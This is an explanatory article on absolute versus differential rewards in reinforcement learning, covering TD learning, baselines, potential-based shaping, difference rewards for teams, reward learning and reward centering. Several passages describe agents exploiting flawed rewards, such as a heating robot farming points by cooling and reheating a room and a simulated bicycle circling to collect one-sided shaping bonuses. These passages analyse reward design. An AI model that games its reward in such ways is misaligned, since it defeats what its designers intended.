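# Absolute and Differential Reward in Reinforcement Learning: Effects on Learning, Exploration and Oversight

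## What is the difference between absolute and differential reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and someone must choose what it measures. An absolute reward measures a level, such as the temperature of a room or the share of a task completed. A differential reward measures the difference between that level and a reference, such as the level a moment ago, the average so far, or the score of a rival attempt. Both kinds are common, and the choice between them affects how quickly a program learns and sometimes what it ends up doing.

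A robot controls the heater in a cold room. Its designer can reward it for the temperature the room reaches, or for the rise in temperature since the last reading. These are different instructions, as a deliberately simple example shows. Every ten minutes, the robot switches the heater on or off. Ten minutes later, the room is at 20 °C if the heater is on and 15 °C if it is off. The room starts at 15 °C, and the robot makes six decisions over an hour. It loses one point for the electricity used in each ten minutes of heating.

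### The basic terms

The robot is the *agent* and the room is its *environment*. The *state* is the situation in which the robot chooses, here the current temperature and the time left. The *actions* are on and off. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2025) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

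The sum of rewards from some moment onwards is the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* gamma (γ) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its policy, and the value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

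The heating evening is an *episodic* task because it ends and the next one starts afresh. A thermostat that runs year after year has a *continuing* task, where an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. Designers therefore either discount future rewards or judge the agent by its average reward per step. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats the average as the real goal in continuing tasks and the discount factor γ as a setting of the learning algorithm.

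### What the robot does under each reward

Here is what three plans for the evening earn, electricity included and without discounting.

| Plan | Reward for temperature | Reward for rise in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Heat for the whole hour | 114 | −1 |
| Heat for the last ten minutes only | 94 | 4 |
| Leave the heater off | 90 | 0 |

Under the absolute reward, ten warm minutes earn 20 − 1 = 19 points and ten cold ones earn 15, so the best policy heats throughout. Under the differential reward, the intermediate readings cancel, so the total is the final temperature minus the initial one, minus the electricity penalty. The best policy then leaves the room cold for fifty minutes and warms it just before the hour ends. Even if electricity were free, both heating plans would earn 5 points under the differential reward, while the absolute reward would still be higher for heating throughout.

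Discounting makes the cancellation inexact, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for a reward of the same form. In this example, though, the agent still scores higher by leaving the occupants cold until the last minute. With γ at 0.9, last-minute heating earns about 2.4 points and heating throughout earns about 0.3. If the task never ends, the best policy never switches the heater on, because the rise to 20 °C earns 5 points once, while the penalty for the electricity needed to stay there totals 10 points after discounting.

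*SDGym* (2023), a toolkit for training agents in simulations of changing systems, uses the change in a state variable from one step to the next as its basic reward. One variant gives 1 for any increase and 0 otherwise. Under that variant, a heating robot could earn reward repeatedly by letting the room cool and then reheating it, because cooling is not penalized. *HOFLON* (2025), a method for steering industrial processes through a change of product, combines absolute and differential reward. It adds a term for closeness to the target to a term for one-step improvement, and subtracts a penalty for abrupt control moves.

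The right form depends on whether the designer wants a level maintained or only reached. People in a room want it to stay warm. An agent usually only needs to finish its task by the end, and rewarding the level can then backfire. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-and-language model to solve tasks that spread over a series of images. After every action, a checker scored roughly what share of the required subgoals the agent had backed with evidence. One version of the reward gave the agent that share at every step, so an early subgoal kept adding reward until the episode ended. The other gave only the change in the share, so each subgoal added reward once.

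On 500 test episodes, the reward for change led to full completion in 25.8% of cases. The reward for the level led to full completion in 22.6%, slightly below the 23.8% from training with no progress reward. The gap between the two progress rewards is 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6. This interval accounts for chance in the choice of test episodes but not in the training run. Murphy warns that reinforcement learning experiments can vary a great deal, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution.

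*Tev* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long computer tasks, also rewards changes in progress. The total progress reward depends only on the final state of the agent's workspace, so two attempts that reach the same state by different routes receive the same progress reward. This total is at most 0.25, so every attempt that passes the task scores higher than every attempt that fails.

### Two ways to learn from a reward

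So far we have assumed that the robot already has a best policy. In practice it has to find one, and the learning algorithm may do its own subtraction.

One route is to learn values and let them guide the choice of action. The learner keeps an estimate V of the value of each state and corrects it after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The part in brackets is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*: the reward that came in, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value that the learner had predicted for the current one. The small number η is the learning rate. Suppose that the robot is paid for temperature, has half an hour left in a room at 20 °C, and estimates 50 more points. It heats, earns 19, and puts the remaining twenty minutes at 38. Without discounting the TD error is 19 + 38 − 50 = 7, and with a learning rate of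 0.1 the estimate moves from 50 to 50.7. (The correct figure is 57.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the TD error to surprise on a car journey. A driver expects a 30-minute trip but, after 10 minutes on the road, expects to need 35 more. The new total is 45 minutes, so the error is 15. A positive error is bad here because it means a longer trip, but it is good when the prediction is of reward. The driver can notice the error before arriving, which is the practical attraction of the method. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a learner that waits for the actual return can update only after the episode ends, while a TD learner can update at every step.

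The other route skips the values and adjusts the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and after an undiscounted episode the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, changes them like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The expression after $G_t$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable. The algorithm moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the return that followed, so a return of 114 produces a larger step than a return of 94.

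Learning methods also differ in whose experience they can use. *On-policy* learning uses actions that the policy in training has chosen, so the learner must gather new data after each update. REINFORCE works this way. *Off-policy* learning can use actions from another policy or an older one, so the robot could learn from last winter's heating log. Q-learning, the standard example, does this by assuming in each update that the action with the highest estimated value will come next, even if the log records a different one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, off-policy methods get more out of each piece of data but are harder to keep stable.

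### Where the subtraction happens

A reference level can appear in the designer's objective, in the learner's update rule, or in a reward that the agent generates for itself. The formula, reward minus reference, may look the same in each case but serve a different function.

Rewarding the rise in temperature subtracts the current thermometer reading within the objective. REINFORCE can instead keep the absolute reward and subtract the same reading in its update rule, using $G_t - T_t$ in place of the return $G_t$, where $T_t$ is the temperature at the moment of choice. If the first decision of the evening comes at 15 °C and the heater runs from the second decision on, heating at once leads to a return of 114 and waiting ten minutes leads to 110. Subtracting 15 in the update rule changes these to 99 and 95, so heating at once is still ahead by 4 points. When the subtraction is in the objective,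 heating at once earns −1 and waiting earns 0, so waiting comes out ahead.

The difference arises because, in the objective, the robot's actions affect later deductions. The 20 °C that it reaches with its first action is subtracted from its second reward, and the return of the first action includes that deduction, so the robot gains by keeping the reference low. In the update rule, each reading affects only the decision taken at that moment, and no decision can alter a reading that the thermometer has already given. Murphy proves more generally that a reference depending only on the state, called a *baseline*, drops out of the expected update because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to one.

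Value learners can also subtract an average reward within the update rule. Naik and colleagues keep a running average of the rewards so far and subtract it from each reward before computing the TD error, a method called *reward centering*. A robot that heats more will raise its own average, but the update rule does not penalize heating for this increase.

The third location is harder to classify. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the designer's goals from the agent's internal rewards, and look for the internal rewards that best serve those goals, even if the two differ. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent's own program computes from its state or its learning. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the approach within reinforcement learning to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber devised methods for a kind of artificial curiosity. Our robot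 might earn a bonus equal to the difference between the temperature it forecast and the temperature it measured. The subtraction takes place inside the agent, but the result is added to the return like any other reward, so the robot can earn more of it by seeking out conditions that it forecasts badly. An intrinsic reward therefore counts as part of the objective when we determine which behaviour is best.

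### Why subtract at all

One reason to compare reward with a baseline is to reduce noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes unsteady policy updates to the small number of attempts from which the learner usually estimates the return. A sensible decision can score poorly by chance, for example because someone left a door open. A good baseline makes the updates less erratic without changing their expected direction.

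Adding a large constant to every reward can also make learning harder. Naik and colleagues show that every discounted value contains the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state. If a robot's reward is a temperature reading, switching from Celsius to kelvin adds about 27,300 points to every value at a γ of 0.99. The learner must estimate this offset accurately before it can detect differences of a few points between actions. The sign of a reward can matter too. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) offers rewards that penalise distance from a target, as well as the same rewards shifted up by a constant, because some agents learn differently from positive and negative rewards.

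Feedback can also be sparse, with many tasks giving zero reward for almost everything the agent does. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) also lists delayed and ambiguous rewards as difficulties. Rewarding each bit of progress gives the agent feedback to learn from early on. However, fixing sparse feedback usually requires a new reward, which can change the goal, whereas noise and offsets can be handled within the learning rule without that risk.

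The reference level itself can be any of the following.

| Reference level | In the heated room | Usual place of the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 273 off every reading in kelvin | Objective |
| The average reward | What ten minutes have earned on average so far | Learning rule |
| The predicted value of the state | The return expected from here; what an action adds to it is its *advantage* | Learning rule |
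| The mean score of other attempts | The average total of several evenings with the same start | Learning rule |
| The agent's own forecast | The temperature that the robot predicted | Intrinsic reward |
| A target or ceiling | 21 °C, above which further heat earns nothing | Objective |
| A past level | The last reading, or the warmest one yet, on this evening or any before it | Objective |

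## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Rewarding the heating robot for the rise in temperature changed its best policy, while subtracting the same reading inside REINFORCE did not. Some changes to the objective also leave the best policy unchanged, because they raise or lower the return of every policy by the same amount. Designers use these changes to make a reward easier to learn from. Other changes look just as harmless but make the agent prefer a different policy.

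### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe. If every reward doubles, so does every return, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. (A negative factor turns the ranking upside down, and a factor of zero makes all policies equal.)

A change that keeps rewards in the same order can still change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 3 and a coin toss that gives 5 or 0. The toss averages 2.5, so the sure reward is better. Squaring all the rewards preserves their order, but the toss now averages 12.5 and the sure reward is only 9, so the toss is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude that changes that keep the order of rewards and leave zero at zero do not in general preserve the best policy.

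Adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a continuing task. With discounting, it adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return. If the goal is the average reward per step, it raises every policy's average by c. In an episodic task without discounting, it adds c times the number of steps to the return. The agent's actions often affect that number, so the constant can change which behaviour is best.

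Suppose route A takes 3 steps and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, while route B takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 2. Without discounting, B is better. If we subtract 0.2 from the reward at every step, A's total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and B's is 2 − 2 = 0, so A is better. The choice flips once the deduction exceeds 1/7 per step, because B's reward is 1 higher but takes 7 more steps to reach. Adding a constant at every step instead favours longer routes, and the agent may do best by never arriving.

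For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) restricts common offsets to continuing tasks. An offset also leaves the best behaviour unchanged when all episodes have the same fixed length. The heating robot always makes six decisions in its hour, so adding a constant to each reward changes every plan's total by six times that constant.

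Skalse and colleagues treat an episode as an endless task in which the terminal state leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0. The deduction changes the choice of route because it stops on arrival and so does not apply to that state. If the traveller kept losing 0.2 per step after arriving, both routes would have the same total deduction of 0.2/(1 − γ) under discounting, and the choice between them would not change.

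Turning the episodes into a continuing task removes the sensitivity to constants, but the conversion can itself change which policy is best. If the traveller goes straight back to the start after each arrival, route A earns 1/3 of a point per step and route B earns 1/5, so A is better even with no constant subtracted. Wan and colleagues saw something similar when they converted standard robot and video-game benchmarks this way, counting each reset as an ordinary step with a penalty. Agents trained on the continuing versions learned to collect higher rewards but triggered resets more often.

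### Potential-based shaping

Two rewards can share a best policy but differ in how quickly an agent learns it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, ran Q-learning in a small grid with about 5,000 random reward functions that all had the same best policy, and learning speed varied widely. A designer therefore has good reason to add hints about progress, provided the hints do not change the goal.

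Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard recipe. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for instance minus the distance to the goal. Then, on each step from s to the next state s′, add this to the reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

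$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. In a continuing task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the other term approaches zero. In an episodic task, it is zero if every terminal state has zero potential. In both cases, the returns of all policies change by exactly −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same.

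Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the original paper, derives the result for individual actions. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation states that this equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

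$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big) \big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the task with the extra reward, so its optimal action values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

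The requirement that the potential be zero at terminal states is easy to overlook. Suppose a maze has a left exit with a reward of 5 and a right exit with a reward of 3, with no discounting. If the designer gives the right exit a potential of 4 and every other state a potential of 0, the return for leaving by the right rises to 7, and the agent prefers the worse exit. If there is only one exit, the agent is certain to reach it and there is no discounting, the exit can have any potential, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. With discounting, the added amount is γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on how long the agent takes to reach the exit, so a nonzero potential there can change which policy is best.

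The heated room example also breaks this condition. Without discounting, the rise in temperature is a potential difference, with the temperature as the potential. It gave the robot a reason to heat only because the potential at the end of the hour was the final temperature instead of zero. If the designer had set that final potential to zero, every plan would have received −15 from the temperature term, and only electricity use would have determined which plan was best. Potential-based shaping doesn't specify a goal, so it has to be added to a reward that does.

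In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If the designer assumes nothing about how the environment responds to actions, any change other than a positive linear transformation or the addition of a potential difference may lead to a worse policy. More changes are safe when the designer knows the environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives the exact set. The new state values can be any function Ψ, provided that in each state s the expected reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Building such a reward requires already knowing the optimal actions. The new reward may also rank the suboptimal policies differently, which matters because learning algorithms often don't reach the best policy.

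Klassen points out that setting the potential Φ to the optimal value V* makes the optimal value of the shaped task zero everywhere. The shaped reward is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the TD error of a learner whose predictions are perfect. The best action earns zero on average, and a worse one earns a negative average equal to the long-run reward it loses, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. V* isn't known in advance, but a rough estimate can help. In one of the original grid-world experiments, each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential estimated V* as minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind cut learning time substantially.

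Adding a potential-based shaping reward is equivalent to changing the learner's initial action values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with the shaping reward makes the same updates as an agent without it whose action values start at the potentials, Φ(s). The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), and that difference cancels in the TD error. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable.

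### Paying for a level or for its change

Designers often leave out the γ and reward the plain change in some quantity $x$, $x_{t+1} - x_t$. How closely this agrees with rewarding the level of $x$ depends on discounting and on whether the task ends.

Without discounting, the changes add up to $x_T - x_0$, as in the evening heating example. If the task never ends and the goal is to maximise the average reward per step, rewarding only the change in $x$ can't distinguish between policies when $x$ stays within bounds, because every policy then has an average reward of zero.

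With discounting and an endless horizon, the result is quite different. A plain change splits into two parts:

$$x_{t+1} - x_t = (\gamma x_{t+1} - x_t) + (1-\gamma)\,x_{t+1}$$

The first part is potential-based shaping, and its discounted sum is $-x_0$. The second part is the new level, scaled down by 1 − γ. Adding them up over time gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (x_{t+1} - x_t) = -x_0 + (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t x_{t+1}$$

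The return for change is therefore the return for level multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the heated room with free electricity, no closing time and a γ of 0.9, heating all the time earns 200 for level and 5 for change. Heating in alternate ten-minute periods, starting with the first, earns about 176 for level and 2.6 for change. Leaving the heater off earns 150 for level and 0 for change.

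The factor 1 − γ matters once the reward has other terms, such as the electricity penalty. At a γ of 0.9, rewarding change instead of level gives temperature a tenth of the weight but leaves the electricity penalty at full weight, which is why the robot rewarded for change never heats in an endless task. Multiplying the change by ten restores temperature's weight. Constant heating then earns 50 points for the rise and loses 10 for electricity, so it scores 40 points more than leaving the heater off, the same difference as under the level reward (190 against 150).

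A discounted task that ends falls between these cases. Apart from the usual discount for delay, each temperature before the last has a weight of 1 − γ, and the last has a weight of 1. With γ at 0.9, the final temperature therefore counts ten times as much as any other, which is why last-minute heating was still best when the evening's rewards were discounted.

### Rewarding gains and ignoring losses

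These results depend on the agent losing as much when x falls as it gains when x rises. Klassen uses a bicycle on a short track to illustrate what happens otherwise. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forwards now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forwards and back again gains 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this any number of times before it reaches the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each move backwards, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

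The example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, described in a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

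Circling was a sensible response to the reward. Suppose the bonus is one point per metre gained on a distant goal. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the rider 60 metres closer on one half and takes it 60 metres further away on the other. A two-sided reward adds 60 points and then subtracts them, so the lap earns nothing. A one-sided reward doesn't subtract points when the rider moves away, so each lap earns 60 points for no net progress, and circling is easier to keep up than a long ride to a particular spot. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs of this sort to extra rewards that are not potential differences.

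Punishing losses does not always close the loophole. If a robot earns 1 point for any rise in temperature and loses 1 point for any fall, it can let the room cool by five degrees in one step and then warm it one degree at a time, for a net gain of 4 points. Without discounting, the important condition is that the extra rewards add up to zero around every loop that leads back to the same state. Potential differences always meet this condition, because their total depends only on where the agent starts and ends.

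### Difference rewards in a team

When several agents share a reward, a reference level can help separate each agent's contribution. Suppose three robots clear a warehouse and all receive the team's score. If one works well while the other two do badly, its learning algorithm will treat its good decisions as poor ones. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this effect for policy-gradient methods, where other agents' contributions add noise to each agent's update and slow its learning.

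A *difference reward* subtracts the score that the team would have received if this agent had taken some default action, such as standing still, while all the others did what they did:

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, a \text{ with agent } i\text{'s action replaced by the default})$$

If the team scores 10 and would have scored 7 with the robot idle, the robot's reward is 3. If a better action raises the team's score to 12, the robot's reward rises to 5. The score and the reward both rise by 2 because the robot's action does not affect the reference of 7. For a single decision, each agent therefore has the same incentive as under the team score, but its reward contains much less noise from its teammates. If two robots go to a box that either could move alone, neither is rewarded for it, which is useful information for a team that needs to spread out.

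*Learning Multiple Coordinated Agents under Directed Acyclic Graph Constraints* (2023) describes earlier work by Devlin and others that combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping. The combination keeps the optimality guarantee, but it assumes that all agents share a task and that a central system hands out the rewards.

*Difference rewards policy gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) presents Dr.Reinforce, a method that uses difference rewards within REINFORCE. Choosing a good default action can be difficult, so the method instead subtracts the average team reward over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by its current policy. When the reward function is unavailable, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR learns it with a neural network.

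Castellini and colleagues tested Dr.Reinforce, which uses the true reward function, and Dr.ReinforceR, which learns one, on a ten-by-ten grid with teams of 3, 5 and 8 agents and 30 runs of each method. In the rover task, the agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. The reward depended on how far each landmark was from its nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. Both versions beat every other learning method in the comparison, although their advantage shrank as the teams grew. In the other task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey within one cell of them. Dr.ReinforceR did about as well as Dr.Reinforce, but plain REINFORCE came close, probably because each predator could contribute without much coordination. Dr.ReinforceR did not always do as well as Dr.Reinforce. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version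 of the work with ten runs per method, reports that Dr.ReinforceR struggled with eight rovers while Dr.Reinforce did not.

Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, as a baseline would. The proof works for a single decision but has a gap when there are several. The amount they subtract from an action's return includes references from later states, and the action helps to determine which states those are. Each later difference reward also averages zero under the agent's own policy, so the expected update credits an action only with its immediate effect on the team reward. A robot that spends a step unlocking a door would get no credit for the boxes its teammates later carry through it. Castellini and colleagues accept a closely related objection for agents with a limited view of the environment, where the lemma fails because an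 agent's later history depends on its earlier actions, just as later states do.

This is the heating robot's problem again, with an agent whose current action changes what the algorithm later subtracts. It need not ruin performance when good actions bring a quick benefit. In the rover task, each step towards an uncovered landmark improves the score at once. The predators' reward is sparser, so their success is harder to explain this way, though a neural network may generalise from positions next to the prey to those further away.

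COMA, an older method that served as the main comparison, avoids the gap by taking the difference between long-run values. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value over this agent's alternatives at that one moment, so later effects stay in the calculation. But COMA has to learn those values, and it learned them badly here. On the rover task, its prediction errors could exceed the whole range of the values it was predicting. On the predator task, it did worse than a simpler method that used learned values without the subtraction. Predicting the immediate reward is easier, which probably accounts for much of Dr.Reinforce's advantage.

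### How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

If many rewards lead to the same behaviour, nobody can recover the original reward from behaviour alone. This matters for *reward learning*, in which an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations or from people's choices between two attempts at a task. Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains uncertain about the reward even with unlimited data, and a few of their results follow.

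| What the algorithm observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An expert who sometimes takes each of the optimal actions and never any other | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, by a known formula | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
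| The exact return of every complete run | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state, and any change to rewards that are out of reach |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to rewards that are out of reach |

An imperfect expert is more informative than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad that mistake is. A person's noisy choices between runs are informative for the same reason. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers one run to another depends on the difference between their returns. With the noise parameter at 1, a person picks the better of two runs 73% of the time if its return is 1 point higher and 95% of the time if it is 3 points higher. Given enough choices, an algorithm can work out the difference in return from how often the person picks each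 run.

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the rewards. If the judge always ranks 5 above 3 and 3 above 0, the answers would be the same for rewards of 25, 9 and 0. Those answers alone can't determine whether the agent should take the sure reward or toss the coin. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons between fragments of runs are not always enough to find the best policy, while noisy ones are. The result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on people's errors following the assumed model, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisy in exactly the way assumed.

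Even noisy choices between complete runs cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Adding ten points to every run's total would not change the differences between runs, so it would not change how likely each choice is. The best policy would also stay the same for an agent that remains in the environment where the data came from.

Moving to a different environment is riskier. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 4 for X and 0 for Y averages 2, and so does a reward of 0 for X and 4 for Y. An expert would behave the same way under both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If X has a 90% chance in the new environment, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4, and the two rewards may lead to opposite decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any data with this ambiguity, the learned reward for an action can have practically any average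 value wherever the action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. It applies even to small differences, such as those between a simulator and the real robot. Potential-based shaping does not have this weakness, because its terms cancel along whatever path the agent takes.

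## Why does adding a constant to every reward change learning and exploration?

In a continuing task, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies, but it can determine how soon an agent finds the best policy, or whether it finds it at all. An agent that learns values has to estimate the constant's contribution to each value. Until it has done so, its estimates for actions it has tried often are not directly comparable with its estimates for actions it has never tried.

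### The offset inside every value

David Blackwell worked out in 1962 what a discounted value consists of. If a policy π earns an average reward of r(π) per step, the value of a state s is

$$V(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + D(s) + \varepsilon(s)$$

The first term is the same in every state. The second is the *differential value*, the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average reward from each. It measures how much more the agent will collect from this state than it would at the policy's average rate. The last term is an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only the differential value and the error term vary between states, so the choice of action depends only on them.

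Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that loops through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. It earns 3 on leaving A and nothing on the other two moves, so its average reward, r(π), is 1. The centred values below are the discounted values minus r(π)/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

| State | Value, γ = 0.9 | Value, γ = 0.99 | Centred, γ = 0.9 | Centred, γ = 0.99 | Differential value |
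|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.07 | 101.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1 |
| B | 8.97 | 99.00 | −1.03 | −1.00 | −1 |
| C | 9.96 | 100.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |

You can check the last column by subtracting the average reward, 1, from each reward. Starting from A, this leaves 2, −1 and −1, repeating, so the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts all three values by about 90 points, while the gap between A and B stays close to 2. The learner then has to detect that gap between two values near 100, and errors of 1% in opposite directions are enough to erase it.

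The shared part is also slow to learn. Suppose all three estimates start at zero and have risen to x. The average reward is 1 and the next state's estimate is also x, so the average TD error is 1 + 0.99x − x, or 1 − 0.01x. With a learning rate of 0.1, each round of updates removes only a thousandth of the remaining distance to 100, so getting halfway takes about 690 rounds. With γ at 0.9, the estimates approach 10 instead, and getting halfway takes about 69 rounds.

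Naik and colleagues argue that using a neural network's bias term (a constant added to the output) to learn the offset does not bring the same gain in speed. They reason that the bias term settles at a level that depends on the network's other inputs, and that it has to learn at the same time as all the other weights.

### Reward centering, step by step

Reward centering estimates the offset once, as a single number, instead of relearning it in every state. The simple version keeps a running average $\bar R$ of the rewards and subtracts it inside the TD error:

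$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(r_t - \bar R)$$

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t - \bar R + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here β is a second learning rate. If the estimated average reward $\bar R$ is accurate, the learner ends up with the centred values in the table. Adding a constant to every reward then raises $\bar R$ by that constant and leaves the values unchanged.

Naik and colleagues point out that reward centering is potential-based shaping with the same potential, r(π)/(1 − γ), in every state. Because the potential is not zero when an episode ends, centering can change the goal of episodic tasks, so it suits continuing ones.

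Their first experiment used a row of seven states and a policy that steps left or right at random. The reward is 7 for stepping off the right end and 1 for stepping off the left, and the agent then returns to the middle. A trip averages 16 steps and a reward of 4, so the average reward per step is 0.25. Without centering, the initial error in the values is around 2.5 at a γ of 0.9 and 25 at a γ of 0.99. Over 50 runs of 50,000 steps, simple centering reduced the error much faster than plain TD learning, especially at the higher γ. Its final error was slightly higher because its estimate of the average reward kept changing.

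The simple version is less reliable off-policy, because the running average reflects the policy that gathered the data and not the policy under study. The learner can reweight each reward by how likely the policy under study was to take the same action, but this corrects only for the choice of action, not for the states in which the data-gathering policy spends its time. In the seven-state row, Naik and colleagues gathered data with a policy that stepped right 70% of the time, which kept the agent near the end with the higher reward. The estimate of the average reward rose past the true value of 0.25 and settled at about 0.5. The error in the values fell at first, rose sharply as the estimate overshot, and later fell again.

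If the estimated average reward is wrong by k, every value is offset by k/(1 − γ), so at a γ of 0.99 an error of 0.25 shifts all the values by 25 points. A lookup-table learner still converges with this offset, but it takes longer. Ordinary TD learning, for example, can be seen as centering with the average fixed at zero, which is usually wrong, and it still converges.

The second version, TD-based centering, updates the average with the TD error instead of the raw reward:

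$$\delta_t = r_t - \bar R + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\rho_t\,\delta_t \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,\rho_t\,\delta_t$$

The factor ρ is the probability that the policy under study would take the action, divided by the probability that the data-gathering policy takes it. Once the value of a high-reward state accounts for its reward, that reward no longer raises the estimate $\bar R$. If $\bar R$ is too low, however, the TD errors tend to be positive across all states, and the estimate rises. In the seven-state row, this version kept the estimate much closer to 0.25.

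TD-based centering usually leaves a little of the offset in the values. In a lookup table, each update changes the average-reward estimate $\bar R$ by β/η times the change in the state's value, so if both start at zero, $\bar R$ always equals β/η times the sum of all the values. In the three-state loop, with a γ of 0.99 and β a third of η, $\bar R$ settles at 100/101, or about 0.990, instead of 1. This shortfall of about 0.01 leaves an offset of 0.99 in each state's value, compared with 100 before centering, and the values come out at 2.00, −0.01 and 0.99.

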